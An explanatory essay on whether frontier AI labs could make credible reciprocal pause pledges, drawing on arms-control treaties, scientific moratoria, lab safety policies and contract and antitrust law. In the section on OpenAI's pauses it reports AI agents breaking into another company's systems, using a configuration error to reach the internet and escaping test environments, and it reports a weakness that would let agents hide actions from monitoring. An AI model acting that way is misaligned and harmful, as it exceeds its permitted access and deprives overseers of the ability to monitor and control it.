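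The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave notice of US withdrawal in December 2001, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states, and the treaty ended six months later. Russia called the decision a mistake but had few ways to punish the United States for it. The day after the treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which had never taken effect and would have required both countries to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles.

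The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of developing a missile forbidden by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles. Russia denied it. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, the treaty ended on 2 August, and on 18 August the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. A state can use the notice period to prepare for the treaty's end, and a lab could similarly assemble data and staff while formally still pausing.

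Russia then promised not to deploy such missiles in any region unless similar American ones appeared there first. Russia itself decided whether this condition was met. In August 2025 it said that American deployments in Europe and Asia had met the condition and that it no longer felt bound by the promise.

Some treaties restrict withdrawal when members are most likely to want it. Under the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines, a member may leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in 2025, while still at peace, citing the threat from Russia. Ukraine, already at war, could not leave under the clause, so it announced that it was suspending the convention. The rule failed to hold either Ukraine or the other five to the convention in practice, and it may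 have encouraged the five to leave early, since they could not have left once invaded. A pause pledge that barred withdrawal once a rival pulled ahead would give labs the same reason to leave at the first sign that a rival might do so.

### How common exit clauses are, and how often states use them

States rarely withdraw from multilateral treaties. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) counts about 1,500 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral agreements registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. That is about 26 withdrawals a year, or roughly one for every three or four agreements. Many of the agreements have dozens of members, so only a small fraction of memberships ended in withdrawal. Some withdrawals were routine, as when a government left an old labour convention because it had joined a newer one.

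In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 treaties on security, trade, the environment and human rights and found that well over half let members withdraw. Governments seldom use these clauses. Helfer argued that the right to leave makes states more willing to sign and to accept more demanding terms.

The low rate of withdrawal from treaties is weaker evidence than it seems that an AI pause would last. Many treaties require little that governments would not do anyway, so governments have little reason to leave. The agreements that most resemble a pause, in which a few rivals give up something of military value, have a worse record. Still, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years and the INF Treaty 31, far longer than any proposed AI pause.

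### Nuclear limits in 2025 and 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, ended when its term ran out. It took effect in 2011 and capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. The term was ten years, with one possible extension of up to five, which the two countries agreed on in early 2021, days before the deadline. On-site inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would stay within the limits.

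In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year after the treaty expired, provided the United States did the same. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government did not formally accept it, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

Similar offers had worked before. When the first US–Soviet agreement on long-range missiles ran out in 1977, each government announced that it would keep to the limits while the other did. They later did much the same with a successor treaty that the United States never ratified, until Reagan abandoned it in 1986. Satellites let each side count the other's launchers, so neither had to rely on the other's promise. Warheads are harder to count without inspectors, and AI training runs would be harder still.

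The halt in nuclear testing also came under strain. On 30 October 2025 Trump wrote that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosion. Putin nevertheless asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests. In February 2026 a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020 and of using decoupling to hide such tests. China denied the accusation, and the organisation that runs the CTBT's monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion at the time DiNanno gave.

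In 1959, Gates and McCone discussed what counts as a nuclear test and how small a test instruments can detect. Both questions are still open. An accusation that nobody can settle is dangerous for a conditional pledge, because a government that wants to resume can treat its condition as broken.

### Moratoria among scientists

Scientists have agreed to halts much more easily. In July 1974, 11 American researchers led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that might create bacteria with new resistance to antibiotics or spread genes from cancer-causing viruses. They also called for an international meeting in early 1975 to decide how to proceed.

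About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced a seven-month moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments with safety rules. The rules were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous, and a few experiments remained off limits. Paul Berg later recalled that researchers everywhere had observed the moratorium. Anyone tempted to break it knew that a decision was coming soon, and the meeting let the signatories end it together without anyone having to defect.

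The Berg letter had no penalties and no inspectors, but circumstances made both less necessary. Only a few laboratories could do recombinant DNA work, and many of their leaders knew one another. Most of the laboratories depended on public grants, so a scientist who ignored the moratorium risked losing funding as well as reputation. There was also hardly any money to be made yet. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was founded in 1976, the year after the Asilomar meeting.

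The moratorium on mirror life is more open-ended. Mirror bacteria would be built from molecules that are mirror images of those in natural organisms, and might therefore escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections on a huge scale. They recommended that nobody try to create them, and that funders refuse to pay for such work, without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal.

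This reverses the danger condition in the sample AI pledge, under which labs continue until a model crosses a threshold. Here the research stops first, and those who want to resume have to make the case for it. The scientists could accept such a rule without giving up much because they thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, no company was selling one, and they exempted related work, such as mirror-image molecules for medicines. A frontier lab that accepted a similar rule would be giving up its main product. The nearest AI equivalent would be a pledge not to start a line of research that no lab yet depends on for revenue.

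## The AI companies' record: pause clauses, matched pledges and delays

The frontier labs wrote conditional promises into their own policies long before 2026. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI feared that the last stage of a race would leave no time for safety precautions.

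A lab that keeps this promise drops out of the race but does not pause it. The leading lab, now with the other's help, could slow down with less risk of being overtaken, though nothing obliges it to. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and it has never announced that one was. Several labs regard themselves as the careful one, so each could conclude that such a clause should apply to the others.

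### From a promise to pause to a promise to spend a lead

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, bound the company almost regardless of what its rivals did. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be. Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level. It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

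An October 2024 revision widened the exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its models would then add little to the total risk. It promised to acknowledge the danger publicly and to press the US government for regulation.

Anthropic briefly held back a model under this policy. In February 2025, members of its safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help someone make biological weapons. He was then closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which drew on reporting by Bloomberg, he ordered further tests, which took almost a week and showed that the model was less capable than the team had feared. Amodei called the decision painful. If the model had reached the next level,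 Anthropic would have had to weaken it or postpone its release until additional safeguards were ready. A week is too short to tell whether the company would have accepted a delay of months.

Three months later, Anthropic applied that next level to a model for the first time. Earlier that month, it had changed the level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. This shows that a lab can relax a condition it set for itself just before the condition takes effect.

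Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic now commits to a delay only if it has a significant lead and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. It may resume once it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or once it loses its lead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and it made much the same argument again in June. Chris Painter of the evaluator METR told Time magazine the change was a sign that safety methods were not keeping up with capabilities.

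Under the new rule, a lab that is two months ahead can delay for at most two months. This limits how long it can receive the −2 payoff that a lab in the three-lab example gets by pausing alone. But labs behind the leader never have to pause, and if A, B and C were level, none of them would have to. The rule therefore requires least in a close race, when labs are under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic must also estimate its lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models.

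### Clauses that lower safeguards when a rival does

In their safety policies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both give rivals' behaviour as a reason to do less on safety. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model has "Critical" capability if it could open new routes to severe harm, and it also needs safeguards during development.

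OpenAI added that it might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase them. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its measures would protect society only if other developers took similar ones, and that its own adoption might depend on whether they did.

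The companies have a reasonable argument, since refusing to help a would-be attacker achieves little if another lab's model will help instead. But these clauses work in the opposite direction from a conditional pause, because they let labs weaken their safeguards when a competitor does. Suppose labs A, B and C each have safeguards rated 10, and C cuts its own to 4. If A and B have promised only to stay more protective than C, both can drop to 5. The least careful lab then sets the pace, which is what Anthropic said it feared from pausing alone.

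In September 2026 Altman pointed out a gap in policies of this kind, saying they had focused more on the release of finished models than on what happens during development, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", a structured argument that the work is safe, before any large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable.

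### "We expect that we would slow down"

Anthropic's June 2026 statement comes closest to "I will if you will". Anthropic wrote that if there were a way to verify a pause, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

"Expect" makes this a prediction. If Anthropic kept training after its rivals had stopped, it could say it had wrongly predicted its own behavior or that circumstances had changed. The 2018 OpenAI charter, by contrast, used the words "we commit". The phrase "slow down or temporarily pause" also doesn't specify how much a lab would slow down, so a lab could respond to a rival's complete halt with a small slowdown.

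Anthropic did not define "near the frontier", so it is unclear whether the term covers the Institute of Foundation Models, whose researcher said it was about six months behind the leaders. Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would need labs in several countries, which suggests that at least one Chinese developer would have to join. Each additional lab whose participation is required gains a veto over the pause.

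Anthropic also did not name an adjudicator, although it listed one among the requirements for a credible pause. For now, Anthropic itself would judge whether its condition had been met. It can also make the condition more likely to be met, since it promised that its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would help build the verification systems. Its spending on those systems is a better guide to its intentions than the wording of its commitment.

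A promise with this many conditions may never take effect, as Tech Trenches objected, and the company can meanwhile take credit for restraint it never has to show. The usual reply is that the statement still provides useful information. If labs are in a stag hunt, where they fail to pause only because each doubts the others, a public statement of willingness reduces that doubt. Employees and governments can also hold the company to what it said.

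The statement reveals more about a lab's intentions when others are more likely to call on the lab to act. Suppose lab C privately opposes any pause but gains goodwill worth 0.1 units by saying it would join one on a certain condition. If the others met that condition, C would lose 2 units, either by pausing or by being seen to refuse. C therefore benefits from making the statement as long as the chance of the others meeting its condition is below 5 per cent. Below that level, willing and unwilling labs will make the same statement, and the objection is right. Once verification begins to look feasible, that chance rises, and an unwilling lab has a reason to qualify or withdraw its statement.

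Amodei's essay in November could be read as a qualification of this sort. He called pausing undesirable for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. The first reason would not apply to a pause that included China, but the other two might. Mowshowitz took the first as an objection to a halt by American labs alone, and wanted Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that covered everyone. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This commitment has a danger condition but no reciprocity condition, and Mowshowitz found no explanation of how the company would discover that it had been wrong about safety.

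Other leaders have made looser offers, without a date, a measure or a list of the labs that would have to join. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. In September, weeks after more than a thousand lab employees had asked for the means to slow AI down, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company could pace its work, perhaps together with several other labs, but that some might refuse. Ghaffary and Metz reported this from unnamed sources in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*, and quoted Pachocki as hoping "for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". Days later Altman said publicly that pacing did not mean stopping, and that labs need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before starting.

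### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September, Amodei promised unconditionally to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI soon matched the promise. Neither lab had made its promise depend on the other's.

Anthropic risked little by going first, because admitting a few evaluators disrupts a lab much less than stopping its training. Amodei said he encourages rivals to copy such practices by asking recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in it. This may spread practices that a company would rather adopt than lose a good recruit, but it is much less likely to spread a pause.

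On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly that it considers a redaction unjustified. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explained that other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing one part of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

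Negotiating these terms took a month. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators. To guard against leaks, METR's team works under binding agreements and keeps its findings from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

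Clubic also reported that Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets. A rival would need those details to check a pause. METR's staff might see that a large run had begun and still be unable to say so in public. A pause agreement would also have to allow them to tell the other signatories whether a run above the limit was under way. They could do this without publishing anything else about the run.

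METR has made some use of its freedom to publish. In November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

OpenAI's progress is harder to follow. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. In October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents (AI models that act on their own) could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. Mowshowitz thought the labs were right to admit evaluators but had not given them the full employee-like access the labs had promised, partly because they had intellectual property to protect.

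### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI has stopped training twice, both times after its own agents got out of control. In July 2026, a group of these agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that the company was also keeping its largest planned training run on hold.

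In September an internal research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it seems to have begun around 20 September.

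During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own test environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access during frontier training and resumed training.

OpenAI paused because of what its models had done, and it alone decided when they were safe enough to continue. It did not make the pause conditional on other companies pausing too. It has called the competitive disadvantage "real" but has not quantified it.

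The public did not learn until 23 October that training had restarted, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That was 22 days after the restart, twice the length of the pause itself. If Anthropic had stopped in September on condition that OpenAI did too, it could have kept pausing alone for three weeks without knowing that OpenAI had resumed. OpenAI broke no pledge, because it had not promised anyone notice. A reciprocal pause would need signatories to report a restart before it happens.

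### A shared limit measured by perplexity

OpenAI next proposed a limit that every lab would share. On 22 November Pachocki suggested that developers commit not to make models more capable than an agreed level until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In September he had argued that no lab had solved these problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

He proposed setting the level mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Before each new word or part of a word, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. A model that always gave the correct one a 50 per cent chance would have a perplexity of 2. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and lower values mean better predictions. The table shows OpenAI's figures, as set out in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and the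 typical probability each implies for the correct continuation, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Chance given to the correct continuation | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | New abilities, not yet known |

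A limit on perplexity has a practical advantage over a limit on what a model can do. Developers often discover a model's abilities only after training, but they can measure perplexity during training and stop at a chosen point. Publishing the figures was also a small sacrifice, because they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, as Pachocki acknowledged. Anthropic's policy requires it to delay only if it has a lead, and the figures could help it judge whether it does.

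The measure is easy to dispute, though. Labs test their models on different texts, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are only 0.08 apart on OpenAI's scale, so a slightly easier test could hide a large advance. Pachocki conceded that the labs would first have to agree on how to compare scores. Microsoft's AI chief also said the scores were not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. An outside evaluator could partly solve this by running every lab's models on the same secret text.

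Pachocki also admitted a harder problem, which is that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without improving its perplexity score. A lab at the limit could keep making progress that way, much as nuclear powers moved their tests underground after the 1963 partial test ban. This is presumably why he wanted to use perplexity alongside other measurements.

Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) pointed out that the proposal has no figure for the first limit and no starting date. Pachocki suggested one example of what would lift the limit: a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He did not say who would decide whether such a tool worked. That omission matters more than the missing figure, because whoever makes that decision also determines how long the pause lasts.

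Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and said the limits could rise as safety methods improved. A lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and before the first, show that people could still monitor its models. They complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.

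They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and called this a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make. Any lab could agree to that without changing its plans, since none believes it is about to surrender control. The thresholds would be more demanding, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted that the essay did not specify who would check them or what would happen to a lab that crossed one. A few hours earlier, Amodei had welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a common yardstick. But he wanted legislation to set the limits, with public agencies or licensed testers able to block a training run, whereas OpenAI relied on agreement among the labs.

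### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic did not wait for either before taking its measures of 30 November. The company used its delay of at least six weeks to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that he called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, Anthropic's six weeks equal about half of it and OpenAI's 11 days about an eighth. But Anthropic's delay applied to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and the company could keep improving and selling its existing models.

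The 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research delays a company much less. METR's finding gives a rough upper limit on the delay. If AI help doubles the speed of research, 14 days without any help would set the company back by seven days at its normal speed. The true delay is smaller because its researchers can still use the previous model. By the same calculation, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended for everyone would set a company back by at most 30 to 45 days per model. These delays will grow if new models speed up research by more than METR found. Even the longer wait is far shorter than the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed.

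Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks before Amodei announced the delay. They had fallen below their offer price the previous week, then rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. The price of a newly listed share moves for many reasons, so the rise does not show that investors approved of the delay, but they did not immediately punish the company for it. A longer delay, or one that let a rival overtake Anthropic, would be a better test of how investors react.

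### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Amodei, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

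Each company agreed to four layers of oversight. It must monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, and have both an internal team and an external auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board must receive both sets of reports. The Accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, so each company can choose its own.

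No company's duties under the Accord depend on what the others do. The signatories committed themselves to the controls whether or not the controls later became law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The Accord also contains no commitment to pause or slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord could still help with a later pause, because auditors who already know a company's systems could be asked to confirm that a training run had stopped.

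The Accord had no dates for its first two months. Administration officials and the companies set some at a meeting on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by The Standard.

| Date | What the companies are to have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards in place |
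| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance, which they "will aim to" do |

Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but will find it harder to tell whether its minimum standards are demanding, because the statement does not specify the minimum.

### What it would cost to stop

The table compares the companies' main pledges and steps as they stood in early December 2026.

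| Pledge or step | Who can check it | Who can end it | What ending it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June statement | Nobody, until verification exists | Anthropic | Some credibility |
| METR's access to Anthropic | METR | Anthropic or METR | A public dispute if METR objects |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI, which reported its end three weeks late | OpenAI, which has ended it | No visible penalty |
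| OpenAI's proposed limits | Nobody yet | Not in force | Nothing |
| Anthropic's training delay | METR's team, if its access covers training schedules | Anthropic, from January | Nothing, if it says it is satisfied with its safety work |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | METR's team, if it can see how staff use new models | Anthropic, which calls it experimental | Some embarrassment |
| White House Accord | Auditors that each company hires | Each company, for itself | Friction with the White House |

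None of the companies has put up a deposit, handed chips to a custodian or promised its rivals notice before a restart. A company that broke its commitment would risk only its reputation and political goodwill. That may be enough to hold a lab to a 14-day wait, which sets it back a few days. It is unlikely to hold a lab to a long pause, when the gain from restarting would be far larger.

METR's access to Anthropic has the strongest protection, because someone outside the company would notice at once if it ended and would be free to say so. The other steps could lapse quietly. A lab could protect a pause in the same way by asking its evaluators to publish a short monthly confirmation, so that a missing one would serve as a warning.

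### How well companies kept earlier commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight joint voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into a detailed scoring guide and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

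The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero does not necessarily mean that a company left its models unprotected, since the scoring counted only public information and security teams have good reasons not to disclose their measures. Other labs would face the same uncertainty about a pause, because they could not tell whether a signatory that disclosed nothing was complying privately or breaking the agreement.

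At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds at which risks would become intolerable. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in February 2025. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, which amounts to a pledge to pause when a model is too dangerous, whether or not other companies do the same. Twenty companies eventually signed, and 12 had published a framework by late 2025.

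*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded those 12 documents against 65 criteria from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Almost none of the frameworks specified the capability level at which the company would pause development.

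These grades measure how demanding the frameworks are, so a company could score badly while fully following its own framework. They suggest that the February deadline was more effective at getting companies to publish frameworks than at getting them to set thresholds. A company could publish on time but leave out the thresholds that might require it to stop, and the Seoul commitments had no panel to return an incomplete framework for revision.

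Companies have also faced few consequences for breaking commitments. In 2025, about 60 British politicians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of the model's safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments and kept the model on sale.

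## Whether the law would enforce or forbid a pause pledge

The Seoul commitments were voluntary, so the British politicians who accused Google of breaking them had no legal claim to bring. Labs that wanted a legally binding pause could sign a contract. But in the United States, a contract in which competitors promise to stop developing products may break antitrust law, in which case courts would not enforce it.

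### When a pledge is a contract

In US and English law, a promise generally becomes a contract when someone gives or promises something in return for it. Labs that exchange promises to pause meet this test, because each lab makes its promise in return for the others'. They still meet it if the promises are conditional. Courts enforce fire insurance policies, for example, even though the insurer promises to pay only if there is a fire.

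A blog post rarely creates a contract. Anthropic's June statement was a prediction about its own behaviour, addressed to nobody in particular, and it gave rivals no way to accept. But public announcements occasionally bind a company. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball* (1893), the Court of Appeal made an English firm pay £100 to a customer who caught influenza after using its inhaler as directed. The firm had promised the payment in an advertisement, and claimed to have deposited £1,000 with a bank to show that it was sincere. The court treated the deposit as evidence that the offer was serious. A lab that published exact terms, invited rivals to accept by pausing and put money in escrow would be in a similar position.

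US courts can also enforce a promise for which the promisor received nothing in return, if others reasonably relied on it and it would be unjust not to enforce it. Lab B could try this argument if it cancelled a training run because lab A had publicly promised to stop. B would need a definite promise from A, and a judge might ask why a company with its own lawyers had not obtained a signed one.

A right to withdraw can prevent a contract from forming. If a lab may leave whenever it likes without notice, it has not promised anything, and courts call its promise illusory. Even a modest limit on the right to leave is usually enough to avoid this. In *Laclede Gas v. Amoco Oil* (1975), a federal appeals court upheld a propane supply agreement because the buyer could cancel only once a year and on 30 days' notice. The sample pledge allows withdrawal only on 30 days' notice and only if an outsider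 has released a more capable model, so it should easily avoid being found illusory. A clause that let a lab leave when it judged its interests to be at risk would be easier to challenge, though US courts generally require such judgements to be honest.

### What a court would make a cheating lab pay

If A broke the contract, B and C could ask a judge to order A to stop training or pay damages. To get damages, they would have to prove how much A's training had cost them, which is difficult when the harm is a lost lead or a higher risk of disaster. Companies often avoid this problem by agreeing on a sum in advance. US courts enforce an agreed sum that is reasonable compared with the expected or actual loss, but strike out an unreasonably large one as a penalty.

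This rule limits how strongly a contract can deter cheating. In the three-lab example, A's secret training lowers the payoffs of B and C from 6 to 2 each, so together they lose 8. A gains 2 by cheating, and the sum needed to deter it rises as the chance of detection falls.

| Chance that inspectors catch A | Sum needed to deter A | Compared with the others' loss of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | More than 2 | Far below it |
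| 50% | More than 4 | About half |
| 25% | More than 8 | Just above it |
| 10% | More than 20 | Over twice as much |

Agreed damages equal to the others' loss therefore deter A only if inspectors have more than a one in four chance of catching A. With weaker inspections, the labs would need to agree on a larger sum, which a court might refuse to enforce.

Much the same rule applies to a deposit, but a deposit changes who has to sue. If an escrow agent pays out as soon as an auditor certifies a breach, the cheating lab must go to court to get its money back. Sending the money to a charity instead of the other labs makes the payment look less like compensation and more like a penalty. A fee for leaving openly is safer, because courts generally treat it as the price of an option that the contract allows. The suspension fee in Rosendorff and Milner's model would be such a fee.

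All of this assumes that the contract is legal. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a company sued for breaking a promise may defend itself by showing that the promise violates antitrust law. A lab caught training in secret could therefore argue that its own pledge was illegal.

### The antitrust problem, step by step

Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against a coordinated pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Three labs that sign the sample pledge have clearly made an agreement, but a lab that pauses by itself, even under public pressure, has not, so Section 1 does not apply to it.

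A court would then look at what the agreement restrains. An agreement among competitors to limit what they produce, develop or sell is an output restriction, one of the main things the Act exists to prevent. Labs that promise not to start larger training runs are agreeing to keep better models off the market.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, condemning them without considering the reasons for them. These include price fixing and output restrictions that aren't part of a wider joint project. If a judge put a pause in this category, the labs could not defend it with evidence that it made a disaster less likely.

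The wording of the agreement affects which legal test applies. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, contrasts a promise to slow capabilities collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable. The second promise is much easier to defend, but it doesn't commit any lab to pause.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and that a court could not decide otherwise for one profession. In 1990 the Court also ruled against lawyers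 in Washington, D.C., who had together refused new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees, although they said that better pay would help poor defendants.

By the same reasoning, labs could argue that a pause makes competition work better, perhaps because customers will buy more AI if they trust it, but they could not easily argue that competition itself is too dangerous. Labs cannot count on a court being more lenient about AI, although Felstead conceded that one might be, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. A company that loses a private antitrust suit must pay three times the plaintiff's losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to. The prospect of years in court may deter a lab from signing a pause agreement it could have defended successfully.

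### Why a stronger pledge is easier to attack

The terms that make a pause hold are also the ones that would prove an illegal agreement. Felstead named four such terms: commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection. The sample pledge and the devices that might support it show how a plaintiff could use each one.

| Term | How it helps the pause hold | What a plaintiff could use it to show |
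|---|---|---|
| One text that all three labs sign | No lab has to pause alone | Who agreed, and when |
| A limit on training runs | Each lab knows what counts as cheating | The output the labs restricted |
| Monthly inspections | Cheating comes to light quickly | That each lab policed its competitors |
| Notice before leaving | The others have time to respond | That rivals shared their development plans |
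| A deposit | Cheating stops being profitable | That the labs punished a member for competing |

A vague pledge is harder to challenge in court but easier to break. Labs that dropped the deposit and the inspections and relied on public statements would still face legal risk. Courts can infer an agreement from an invitation and the conduct that follows it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has also acted against invitations that nobody accepted. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a company that printed advertising inserts. On a call with investors, Valassis had in effect offered to end a price war if its only rival did the same. Publicly telling a competitor "I will if you will" can therefore be a legal risk.

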